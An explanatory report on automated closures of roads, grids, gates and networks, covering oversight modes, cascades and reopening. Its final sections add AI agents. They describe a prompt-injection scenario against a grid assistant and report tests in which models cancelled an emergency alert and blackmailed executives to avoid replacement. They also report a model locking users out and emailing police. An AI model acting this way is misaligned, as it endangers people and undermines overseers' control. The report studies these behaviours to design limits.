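| Mode | What the person does | Suggested use | Comparable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds | Braking a train for an earthquake |
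| Human on the loop | Supervises and can interrupt | Steady operation and predictive maintenance | Closing the Maeslant barrier |
| Human in the loop | Has to approve each action | Restoring service | Reopening the road to Zermatt |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and thresholds | Crises and disaster recovery | Setting the barrier's closure level by decree |

They include the stakes, the time available, the complexity of the task and the mental load on the operator among their criteria, but don't say whether the stakes or the time available should take priority when the two conflict, as they do for a tsunami gate.

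The time budget can settle that conflict. If a competent reviewer can't reliably answer in time, requiring approval first will cause missed closures, however high the stakes. High stakes are then a reason to spend more on independent sensors and on ways out for people the closure might trap. Sättele and colleagues' distinction between alarm and warning systems, based mainly on lead time, is cruder but easier to apply.

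Sharma and Pursiainen also suggest that a system may have to switch between modes. Asking for confirmation worked during smaller outages, according to Waymo, but became harmful in San Francisco when requests surged. Switching modes was hard because somebody had to notice the surge and order the change while staff were already overloaded. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Switching automatically at a set queue length would be faster still, but the company would have to decide beforehand which confirmation requests its cars can safely skip.

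Gaube and colleagues separate oversight by timescale. Some overseers correct single outputs in real time, others study results over days or weeks and recalibrate the system, and compliance staff enforce rules and contracts. This gives people a useful role even when there is no time for anyone to approve an action. Nobody can approve an earthquake stop, for example, but engineers can review each one afterwards and adjust the threshold. That helps passengers on later trains, though not those on a train that has already stopped needlessly.

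### Who takes the blame

Critics object that an approver who cannot really influence the outcome mainly serves to take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm they have no power to prevent. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that a person can keep formal authority while the software shapes what they notice and how confident they feel.

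Blame can also distort the decision. An approver who expects punishment for a missed closure will approve everything, so the approval filters out nothing. But Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less harshly than equally harmful action. Under prior approval, inaction leaves the road open or the alert unsent, so a cautious official may hesitate, as officials in Valencia did over a finished flood warning. A veto window reverses this, because the official has to act to stop the closure.

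The reply to the objection is that it applies only to sham approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for holding a person responsible. The system's behaviour must respond to human reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. A reviewer with three seconds and a single confidence score fails the second condition, so the responsibility belongs to whoever chose the threshold and the staffing level. Removing the reviewer would not settle who is to blame, because designers, operators and owners could still blame one another.

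This reply is convincing only if an organisation can show that its reviewers have real influence. Supervisors could plant false alerts among the genuine ones and count how many the reviewers reject. One false alert a week would be enough to distinguish, within a year, a reviewer who catches nine in ten from one who catches half. It is much harder to measure how often reviewers wrongly reject real alerts. In the earlier example where half the triggers were real, the reviewer had to block fewer than 0.45% of needed closures. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 660 realistic drills without a mistake.

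## How closures spread and why reopening is hard

A reviewer usually judges one closure at a time, but a closure can trigger others that no reviewer sees, some within a second. Reopening is much slower because someone has to find out which closures are still needed.

### How one closure sets off another

In the simplest case, one system's output triggers another. On 9 August 2019, apparently after a lightning strike, several British power generators disconnected from the grid at about the same time, and the frequency of the mains supply fell from 50 hertz to 48.8. Almost all of the railway still had power, but software on 29 trains reacted to the drop within a fifth of a second by cutting off their motors, without any human decision, according to the Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020).

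Cancelling the original signal may not stop the actions it has already set off. Police still went to Kenwood High School after reviewers had cancelled the gun alert.

A closure can also shift load onto nearby routes and change the data that software reads. In a hypothetical example of both effects, a valley road carries 900 vehicles an hour and a nearby tunnel carries 1,000. A junction beyond the tunnel lets out at most 1,500 an hour. People stuck in a tunnel are in danger if a fire starts, so software closes the entrance when 100 vehicles are queuing inside.

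Debris sensors now close the valley road, and 80% of its drivers divert to the tunnel. The tunnel receives 1,720 vehicles an hour, 220 more than can leave, so the queue reaches 100 vehicles after about 27 minutes and the software closes the tunnel too. Neither system has malfunctioned, and there is no debris near the tunnel.

If $f$ is the share of valley drivers who divert, the tunnel eventually closes when

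$$1{,}000 + 900f > 1{,}500$$

or when $f$ is above about 56%. A road sign that persuaded half the drivers to wait or turn back would keep the tunnel open.

Closing the tunnel also changes its sensor readings. The queue inside drains in four minutes, and the sensors then show an empty tunnel, although demand is still 1,720 vehicles an hour. Software that reads only the queue will reopen the tunnel, let it fill and close it again.

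### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

All three effects contributed to the blackout that cut off power to more than 50 million people in mainland Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage.

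Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power pulls the voltage down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. For a plant with output $P$ and power factor $pf$, the reactive power is

$$Q = P \tan(\arccos pf)$$

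*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) uses a power factor of 0.98, which makes reactive power about a fifth of active power. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in the minute before the collapse. At that ratio, the grid lost about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption, and the voltage rose.

Power plants protect their equipment with relays that disconnect, or "trip", the plant when the voltage passes a set limit. But a plant that trips stops absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage at other plants. The plants disconnected in the first large trip, near Granada, had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power.

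This timeline combines the panel's briefing with more precise times from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

| Time | Seconds after the Granada trip | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 0 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of wind and solar power |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | 727 megawatts of solar power trip near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 20 to 21 | 928 megawatts of wind and solar power trip in five provinces |
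| 12:33:19 | 22 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | 23 | The link to Morocco trips |
| 12:33:21 | 24 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | 27 | The last link to France trips and the grid collapses |

Each relay protected its own plant, regardless of how a trip would affect the others. The voltage limits also left very little room for error. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with the usual European maximum of 420, but its plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The relays followed their settings, but Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some plants had set them to trip below the required limits, and that some tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

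The grid's main voltage readings did not show how close the first relay was to tripping. When the Granada transformer tripped, its 400-kilovolt side was at 417.9 kilovolts, within even the stricter European limit, but the relay measured the voltage on the other side. Albustami and Taha explain that the ratio between the two sides cannot adjust within a few seconds, so the voltage on the relay's side can exceed its limit while the transmission voltage looks normal.

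Operators had shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and staff had to switch in the rest by hand. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier, when the voltage dipped during two episodes of oscillation on the grid. They had also calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which raised the voltage. After the Granada trip, they had 19 seconds before the next trip and then about one second before the third group of trips began.

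The automatic defences did not help either. They disconnect customers when the frequency falls, which normally means there is too little generation. They worked as designed, but customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it can raise the voltage even further.

People could not practically have approved each trip, and most of the panel's remedies involve better automation. According to Power Magazine, the panel recommends switching shunt reactors automatically and having renewable plants respond to voltage. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The panel also wants grid operators to verify relay settings and investigate every unexpected trip during normal operation, which people have time to do.

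Albustami and Taha propose software that calculates in advance which relays a given trip would set off. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a second trip within the relays' reaction time. Using it on a real grid would require data on each relay's voltage and settings, but Modern Power Systems reports that the panel had great difficulty getting good data from several Spanish companies even months after the blackout. Where data are missing, the software cannot rule out a trip, so an operator with poor data would get many inconclusive results.

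### Why reopening takes longer

The grid collapsed 27 seconds after the Granada trip, but operators did not finish restoring Spain's transmission network until about four the next morning. They tried to restart several regions from local power plants, but the attempts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and elsewhere, so they had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Power Magazine lists other obstacles, including failed phone systems at power plants and distribution companies. Renewable plants that operators could not control also made the small restarted areas unstable.

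A closure usually needs only one trigger, but reopening requires evidence that the danger has passed, an inspection for damage, and a person with the authority to accept the remaining risk. A delay in any of these keeps the closure in place. The order of reopening can also matter, as with San Francisco's jammed driverless taxis. Stanford CIS suggests that remote assistance may handle the order badly if it treats each car as independent.

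A reset rule can prolong a closure after its cause has gone, as happened with the British trains. The supply frequency was back to normal within about four minutes, but 22 of the 29 affected trains could not move until a technician arrived and connected a laptop. Bialek (2019), in a presentation at Cambridge, puts the number of affected trains at sixty, half of which needed a technician. Eighteen technicians were available at first, and some trains were hard to reach. The railway cancelled 371 trains, and two of London's main stations, King's Cross and St Pancras, closed for several hours on a Friday evening.

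The manufacturer, Siemens, had deliberately made resetting harder because the older software let a driver clear a shutdown by resetting the train's battery, even if the shutdown had isolated a dangerous electrical fault. The newer software required a technician for more serious conditions, and Siemens had included low supply frequency among them. An inspection makes sense for a damaged component, which normally affects one train, but a frequency dip affects every train with the same software at once, and the need for protection ends when the frequency recovers. Siemens accepted that the dip should not have required a technician, and the Office of Rail and Road called for a software patch.

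### Separate thresholds for closing and reopening

In Siemens' original design, the trains' power equipment stopped when the frequency fell below 49 hertz and restarted by itself when the frequency rose above 49.5. Using separate thresholds for closing and reopening, called hysteresis, prevents equipment from switching rapidly back and forth when a reading hovers around one threshold.

Suppose a flood gate closes when a gauge reads above 3.00 metres and reopens when it reads below that. The water is at exactly 3.00 metres, and each reading is equally likely to be slightly too high or slightly too low, regardless of the previous reading. With one reading a minute, the software would switch between closing and reopening the gate about 30 times an hour.

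If the gate instead reopens only below 2.90 metres, a reading has to be wrong by five standard deviations to open it at that water level. This would happen about once in seven years. But if the water falls by 20 centimetres an hour, the gate stays shut for an extra half hour.

Hysteresis alone would not be enough for the tunnel in the earlier example. Suppose the software reopens the tunnel when the queue inside falls to 20 vehicles. The queue takes about three minutes to fall that far, and roughly 90 vehicles gather outside in that time. If they enter faster than the junction beyond the tunnel can clear them, the queue inside soon returns to 100. The operator also has to limit the flow into the tunnel to 1,500 vehicles an hour, or reopen the valley road first.

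### Doors that unlock and doors that stay locked

When the power fails, a "fail safe" lock unlocks and a "fail secure" lock stays locked. The Construction Specifier's *Fail safe vs. fail secure* explains that most doors let people out freely with either type, so the choice depends more on security than on life safety. A fail secure lock can still delay firefighters. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, says that firefighters may have a key that overrides the lock and otherwise have to force their way in.

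US codes set stricter rules where a lock could trap people. Security Sales & Integration's *Electric Locks Should Be Tied Into the Fire System* quotes NFPA 101, a life safety code, which requires electrically controlled doors to unlock in the direction of exit if the locking system loses power. Magnetic locks must also release when the power fails. If a sensor releases the lock as someone approaches, a button beside the door must also release it, and so must the fire alarm or sprinkler system.

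Stairwells need a separate rule because people can usually enter them freely but may find the doors back to other floors locked. iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure* (2012), a guide that now covers the 2024 International Building Code, says these doors must unlock if the power fails, a fire alarm goes off in an area the stairwell serves, or emergency staff send a signal. People can then leave the stairwell and look for another way out.

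Some doors are allowed to hold people in for a time. iDigHardware (2023) describes exits that open 15 or 30 seconds after someone tries to leave, but must open immediately if the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. Health care units may lock in patients who need containment if staff, the fire alarm, a remote control and a power failure can each release the doors. Iwate's tsunami gates have small escape doors instead, because opening the gates would let in the water.

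A generator or batteries can keep a fail safe door locked throughout a power cut. iDigHardware's *Fail Safe or Unlock Upon Loss of Power* (2024) describes a dispute over how the code applies when owners want this for security. Having the fire alarm release the lock is more dependable in such a building, because it works whether or not the lock has power. But anyone can then unlock the stairwell doors during a lockdown by setting off the alarm.

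### The Facebook outage of October 2021

Security measures can also slow down the people who come to make repairs. On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone issued a command to assess the capacity of Facebook's backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command disconnected the entire backbone. An auditing program should have blocked it but had a bug (Facebook, 2021).

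An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. If one of these servers cannot reach the data centres, it stops announcing its own address to the rest of the internet. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection, because users can go to another. With the backbone down, no site could reach the data centres, so all the servers stopped announcing their addresses and nobody could reach them, even though they were still running.

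The loss of Facebook's DNS servers did more harm to the repair work than to its apps, which would have stopped working anyway because the data centres were cut off. Many internal tools depended on the same servers. The backup network for remote access was also down, so engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict security made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify. Krebs on Security (2021) passed on reports that employees' badges had stopped opening doors, which Facebook's account does not mention.

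The outage lasted more than six hours, according to Uptime Institute's *Too big to fail*. So many people and machines kept trying to connect that they slowed other parts of the internet and caused problems on mobile networks. The load shifted elsewhere, as it did in the tunnel example, but it came from repeated requests instead of diverted cars.

Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restoring all traffic at once could have overloaded anything from electrical systems to data caches. Engineers therefore increased the load gradually. They had practised this in "storm" drills, in which Facebook deliberately takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline.

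Facebook concluded that stronger everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That may be right, but the company didn't estimate how many intrusions the security prevents. Siemens made a similar choice when it removed train drivers' ability to do the reset themselves, and this protection turned out to be wrong for one of the conditions it covered.

### Safeguards and their limits

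A rate limit caps how much software can shut down in a given time. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted its services for more than 14 hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. As part of the remedy, Amazon is changing its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers and stop using those that fail automatic health checks. InfoQ (2025) reports that Amazon is limiting how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed checks cause it to move traffic elsewhere.

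A similar limit might have kept some of Facebook's DNS servers reachable. But each server would have needed to know how many others had withdrawn, and the network that could have carried that information was down. Choosing a few servers in advance that never withdraw would avoid this problem, but it would sometimes send users to a site with a bad connection.

Rate limits are dangerous when everything needs to close at once. At 20 gates a minute, Iwate's 225 tsunami gates would take more than 11 minutes to close, nearly all of the 13 minutes to spare in a tsunami like the one in 2011. In Spain, preventing plants from tripping could have damaged their equipment. Briefly delaying the trip is safer, as long as the equipment can withstand the higher voltage that long.

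Another safeguard is to make a closure expire unless a person or program renews it. This suits restrictions that people might forget or have no incentive to lift, such as the red health codes in Zhengzhou. An official who wanted to keep protesters away would have to keep renewing each code.

Expiry is riskier for physical hazards, because a failed renewal can reopen a road while the danger remains. Suppose a closure expires every two hours and each renewal has a 1% chance of failing. A closure that needs to last 24 hours requires 11 renewals, so the chance that it ends too early is

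$$1 - 0.99^{11} \approx 0.10$$

or about one in ten. The storm that made the closure necessary could also cut the link that carries the renewals, which would make failure likelier still. For a flood gate or a mountain road, it's safer for a missed renewal to call out an inspector and leave the closure in place.

Manual controls help only if they still work when the automatic system fails, so they need their own power, communications and means of access. At Facebook, the backup network failed along with the main one. The Iberian panel recommends that grid operators and important power plants have at least 24 hours of voice communication that does not depend on public telephone networks, according to Power Magazine. But each manual control gives attackers another way in, and a person who uses one without knowing why the system closed may restore power to a dangerous fault.

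Drills often end once the closure has worked, so reopening, the harder part, goes untested. Facebook's drills had prepared its engineers to restart services gradually, but the company had never simulated the loss of its whole backbone. The Iberian panel wants realistic tests every three years of power plants that are meant to start without outside electricity, and joint restoration drills by grid companies at least as often. But tests this rare provide little evidence of reliability, as is also true of the Maeslant barrier's annual test closures.

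## AI agents with access to infrastructure controls

The relays in Spain and the DNS servers at Facebook followed rules that engineers had written in advance, and investigators could read those rules afterwards. An AI agent chooses its own actions without such rules. If a road authority gave an agent access to its barriers and message signs, the agent would choose which to use, in what order and for how long. It might cope with a flood that nobody had planned for, but it might also close the wrong road for an unforeseen reason.

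### Where AI is in use now

*SoK*, a 2026 review by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes general-purpose AI as increasingly common in the operation of energy, water, transport and communications. This kind of AI can summarise events, write code and operate other software. The AI systems in this table are more limited, and most advise people or do one narrow job.

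| System | What it does without a person's approval | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, for US air traffic | Nothing; it supports recommendations to controllers | In use nationwide since November 2026 |
| Eurocontrol's air traffic tool | Nothing in live service | In testing |
| Gun detectors in schools | Raises an alert, which a person usually checks | In use |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | Drives and stops the car | In use |
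| Earthquake sizing from fibre-optic cables | Nothing | Research |
| CREALP's debris flow model | Nothing | Planned |

Of the six, only the taxis routinely control anything physical, and each car's software controls only that car. None is an agent that can close a road, a flood gate or a railway.

Software that only gives advice changes nothing if people ignore it. For example, a flight keeps its old route if controllers ignore a recommendation from SMART. But a driverless car controls its own movement, so if nobody answers its request, it may stay where it is and block the junction.

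A list of official projects can also miss some uses of AI. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for tools that staff use without approval or documentation. For example, an engineer might paste an alarm log into a public chatbot and follow its diagnosis. The chatbot has no access to the controls, but the engineer does and could move a gate on its advice, even though nobody has tested the chatbot for that purpose.

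### SMART, the US air traffic tool

SMART stands for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories. The FAA introduced it around Washington, D.C., on 21 September 2026 and extended it to all 22 regional control centres on 10 November. Ortutay and Funk (2026), in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, describe how a recommendation reaches a controller:

1. The software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing.
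2. Specialists in an office near Washington use it to find likely congestion and ways around it.
3. They send recommendations to the FAA's command centre.
4. The command centre passes them to air traffic controllers, who can accept or reject them.

One purpose of the SMART software is to make airspace closures smaller. The FAA blocks off stormy airspace in large rectangles, but storms have irregular shapes and often leave gaps that aircraft could safely use. The agency wants to use SMART to find those gaps and reopen airspace sooner. If the software identified a gap in the wrong place, its advice could send a plane towards a thunderstorm, which is a worse error than making the plane wait.

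The FAA says SMART helped reroute 180 flights between September and 10 November, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is three or four flights a day and 30 hours of flying time in total. The figures do not show how often controllers rejected SMART's recommendations or whether they would have found the same routes without it.

Members of Congress questioned the testing before the national rollout. In a letter of 9 October published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they said they had seen no safety evaluation and that some frontline staff had learned of the tool only a few days ahead or not at all. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that 24 House Democrats were still asking for proof of validation on 24 November. They also asked how air traffic control would keep running if the software failed.

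The head of Air Space Intelligence, the company that built SMART, replies that the human operator always decides. That is a real safeguard, but the software still needs testing because controllers are in short supply, and a busy one may accept a bad route without checking it.

### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

Three days after SMART's national rollout, the FAA stopped flights from departing across the United States, and the timing made people suspect SMART. *Entire US Airspace Shut Down* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that afternoon that Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, had said of SMART, "We're looking at that." Ortutay and Funk report that Mullin also said that day that nothing pointed to a link. Air Space Intelligence denied any link. The FAA later ruled SMART out because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

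Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though the ground stop did not directly cause all of them (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*).

FAA head Bryan Bedford gave the most detailed official explanation in testimony to Congress on 1 December. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), technicians had failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October. They returned on 13 November and forced the installation through, although a flaw in the fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring properly. This set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the FAA's network with messages. The FAA had earlier counted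 roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. The network stabilised once the contractor, L3Harris, blocked the El Dorado site and another in Amarillo, Texas.

L3Harris blames the fault on an incompatibility between two types of router and has asked the manufacturer, Juniper, to change its software. Juniper said the device worked as the installer had configured it. Both companies could be partly right, since a forced installation may expose an incompatibility that a normal one would not. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told Congress that the department must watch its contractors more closely, according to Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* (2026). None of these accounts involves AI.

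People ordered this closure, and controllers had good reason to want it because they could not rely on their radar. The flood of messages at times affected both the primary and backup lines, so it was also a common-cause failure.

Investigators could easily rule out SMART because it was separate from the control network. If it had been sending commands over that network, they would have had to check whether its messages had contributed to the flood. The router also shows how much damage one small change can do. L3Harris says it had completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. That record suggests that bad installations are rare, but it is little help in predicting how far the damage from one will spread.

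### What changes when an agent replaces a rule

A rule with one threshold has two possible results, and an engineer can test it with readings just above and just below that threshold. An agent that chooses one of ten commands at each of eight steps can produce $10^8$, or 100 million, different sequences, and each could follow from countless wordings of the reports it reads. Researchers checking the design of the Maeslant barrier's software covered about 500 trillion states, but they had a document that set out the software's rules. An agent's behaviour comes mostly from numbers that its developer adjusted in training, so there is no equivalent document.

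Engineers can limit the effects of an AI agent's decisions even when its reasons are unclear. If the agent can only open or close 12 roads, there are $2^{12}$, or 4,096, combinations of open and closed roads, and engineers could test every one in a traffic simulation.

Attackers can also mislead an AI agent through the text it reads. Thapa and colleagues imagine a grid operator whose AI assistant reads manuals, incident tickets and notices from suppliers. An attacker tampers with one of these, and the assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The human operator, tired and short of time, accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure. The action puts stress on neighbouring systems, and other tools reuse the same false information, which delays the recovery.

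The attacker in this scenario does not need to enter the control room or forge a command, because a genuine operator carries out the action. Authentication, the remedy for Poland's false radio signals, would therefore not stop it. A record of who changed each document would help, and so would a separate program that checks the proposed action against the actual state of the grid. That program would also catch honest mistakes, such as errors caused by an outdated manual.

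Updates create another problem, because a supplier can replace the model behind an agent without any change to the operator's settings, whereas the threshold in a fixed rule stays the same until an engineer changes it. As with the Maeslant barrier, it would take about 300 faultless tests to show that an agent fails no more than once in 100 times, and strictly, that result would apply only to the version tested.

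Repeating the tests is much easier for an agent than for a barrier, because a computer could simulate 300 emergencies overnight. But the operator must be able to keep the old version until the tests are finished, which leaves a security hole open if the update was meant to fix one. Thapa and colleagues add that much AI security research assumes models can be inspected and tested offline, while infrastructure operators run continuously, have little time for tests and often cannot inspect the model.

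Shared models also weaken the protection that comes from having many separate operators. Suppose ten cities each use an agent that wrongly closes a tunnel in one storm out of 100. If the errors are independent, practically no storm will cause all ten wrongful closures. But if the cities use the same model with the same misleading forecast, all ten could wrongly close their tunnels together as often as once in 100 storms. Updating one city at a time would let the others spot a new fault before they install the update.

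### The simulated emergency alert

Those failures require a bad input or an ordinary mistake. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested whether models would knowingly choose a harmful action. Lawfare describes a simulation in which a model monitored a company's emergency alerts and could cancel any it considered unimportant. An executive called Kyle became trapped in a server room as the oxygen ran out, which triggered an automatic emergency call that had to pass through the model. The model would avoid being replaced if he died.

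According to VentureBeat, most of the models cancelled the alert, though the company in the scenario had intended the cancel function for drills. Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived" (Fortune, 2025).

In a related test, models could blackmail a company executive to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These results suggest that switching to another company's model would not have solved the problem, although they do not measure how often each model cancelled the alert.

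One artificial scenario is weak evidence for Lawfare's broad conclusion that the models had virtually no firm limits when their goals or survival were at stake. The researchers built a situation in which killing someone was useful to the model, which rarely happens in a control room. The failure rate for real alerts can't be estimated from this experiment, but it does show that an operator can't assume a model will refuse to cancel a genuine alarm just because someone would die as a result.

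The models are also old by the field's standards, and newer ones may behave better or worse, so an operator needs results for the version it plans to install. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1, a later update of one of these models, includes tests for this kind of misbehaviour.

The imaginary company had also designed its alarm badly. A real emergency call had to pass through the model, and a function meant for cancelling drills also worked on real alerts. Hawaii's missile alert software had a similar weakness, because it showed the same confirmation wording for drills and real attacks. A safer design would prevent the model from stopping a real call. It would send the call straight to the emergency services, give the model a copy, and enable the cancel function only after a person had switched the system to drill mode.

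### Lockouts that nobody requested

A model can also go too far when it appears to be trying to prevent harm. According to a passage from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 system card, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the model frequently took drastic action in tests when three conditions were met: the users were doing something seriously wrong, the model had access to a command line, and its instructions included a phrase such as "take initiative". It locked users out of systems and sent mass emails to journalists and the police, among other actions. Anthropic advised users to be careful with such instructions where their conduct might look unethical.

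An emergency manager might well tell an agent to act decisively to protect the public. Suppose a maintenance crew then switches off the obstruction sensor on a flood gate to test it. An agent that reads only the log could mistake this for sabotage and lock the crew out of the controls. If the gate began to move, the people beside it could no longer stop it. Locking out a real saboteur might prevent a flood, but the log could look the same in both cases.

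Better-worded instructions would reduce this risk, but restricting the agent's account would be more reliable. The account could let the agent report a suspicion to a named safety officer, but not change other people's access or send messages outside the organisation.

Unexpected behaviour has also been reported in a model newer than those of 2025. The October letter about SMART cites a CNBC report from August 2026. According to the report's headline, Anthropic's Mythos created fake identities to fool people in a cyber incident. This is relevant to anyone considering an agent with wide access to a network, though it reveals little about SMART, which only advises.

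### What agents could do better

The best argument for agents is that they can combine kinds of evidence that a fixed rule can't process. In Valencia, an agent monitoring the river gauge, emergency calls and the river authority's emails could have alerted the crisis committee that the calls conflicted with the gauge readings, perhaps well before the emailed warning about the Poyo ravine arrived.

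An agent could also notice how one closure affects another. In the earlier example, closing a valley road filled a tunnel with diverted cars. An agent with access to both systems could suggest holding some drivers back before the queue built up.

Ordinary software could also do much of this. For example, the real-time analysis of track data that the NTSB recommended after the Washington Metro collision does not need an agent. Agents have an advantage with patterns that nobody has thought to program, but those patterns are also the hardest to use in a test.

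AI agents suit slow decisions better than fast ones. Braking a train for an earthquake leaves no time to read reports, and a threshold is enough to trigger the brakes. Reopening a region's roads after a storm can take days, and somebody has to compare inspection reports, camera images and traffic forecasts. An agent could propose an order for reopening the roads, while a person keeps the authority to open each one.

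There is little evidence so far of how large these benefits are. SMART's time savings were measured, but the figures come from the agency that bought the system and concern delays rather than safety.

### Advice within fixed limits

An operator can use an agent without relying on its good behaviour. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose controlling where people deploy a model, which tools it can reach, and what it is allowed to do with them. They chose these external factors because researchers still understand too little about how a model's own abilities and tendencies could lead to a loss of control.

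For an agent that helps to manage mountain roads, the three might look like this:

| What to control | Question for the operator | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | What else could a wrong closure set off? | Simulate the effect on nearby roads, tunnels and ambulance routes |
| Tools | Does the agent need this tool at all? | Gauges, cameras and a form for requesting closures, but no outgoing email |
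| Permissions | What is the least authority that will do the job? | It may request a closure but cannot reopen a road |

These limits work the same way whether an error comes from a hostile goal, a tampered document or a plain bug. Stix and colleagues point out that malfunctions could occur even if researchers solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. Thapa and colleagues recommend a similar approach they call bounded deployment, which adds isolation from other systems, ways to undo an action, and points where a person must give approval.

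The most important distinction in an agent's permissions is whether it can add a closure or cancel one. Suppose a fixed rule misses 5% of dangers and triggers falsely in 1% of safe checks, while the agent misses 20% and triggers falsely in 2%. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Probability of a missed closure | Probability of a false closure |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 5% | 1% |
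| Agent alone | 20% | 2% |
| Either can close the road | 1% | 3% |
| Agent can cancel the rule's closures | 24% | 0.02% |

Even this mediocre agent prevents four-fifths of the missed closures if it can only add closures to the rule's. If it can cancel the rule's closures, missed closures become almost five times as common as with the rule alone. The model in the simulated alert test had the power to cancel. The benefit of adding closures shrinks if the agent and the rule depend on the same faulty gauge, because their errors are no longer independent. Adding closures may also be the wrong choice on a busy motorway, where each false closure is very expensive.

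A simple program, here called a limiter, can cap the extra closures an agent makes. For example, it might let the agent close one road at a time, for 30 minutes, twice a day. The agent could then cause at most an hour of needless closure a day, however badly it malfunctions. The limiter has so few states that engineers can test them all. Closures triggered by sensors would not count towards the limit and would not expire.

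If the agent has found a real danger that the sensors missed, the road will reopen after half an hour with the danger still there. The system therefore has to call a duty officer, who can extend the closure, as soon as the agent closes a road. The rate limit could also block a drastic but correct response, such as closing every road in a valley when a dam is about to fail.

A person could lift the limit in such a case, but only if they were awake and reachable, and Kerr County's senior officials were not. Stix and colleagues warn that future AI systems might manipulate people into granting them more permissions, so the officer should have evidence that does not come through the agent, such as a direct view of the dam's instruments.

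The limiter is still needed even if a person must carry out the agent's advice. In the grid scenario, a human operator took the dangerous action after reading convincing advice. Some limits should therefore apply to every command, whoever sends it. For example, an interlock that keeps a flood gate shut while the water outside is high would block a mistaken command to open it from either an operator or an agent.

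Rate limits also give people time to respond. Thapa and colleagues include the delay between detecting a problem and containing it among their five criteria for judging AI in infrastructure. Hanson reports that Duffy criticised L3Harris for taking too long to find and contain the router fault. If a faulty agent sent one command a second and staff needed ten minutes to disconnect it, 600 commands would get through, whereas a limiter that accepted five an hour would let through no more than five.

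## What the law requires

When a road authority limits what its software may do, it often does so voluntarily. The European Union's AI Act will make some safeguards compulsory, but only for software that counts as AI, performs a safety function and is used in one of a few listed services. Most existing closures depend on fixed thresholds, which the Act does not cover. Older safety standards cover fixed thresholds, but engineers find those standards hard to apply to trained models.

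### What the EU AI Act covers

The Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Sharma and Pursiainen summarise the requirements for high-risk systems as conformity requirements, documentation, robustness, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

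*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only improves efficiency or convenience does not serve a safety function.

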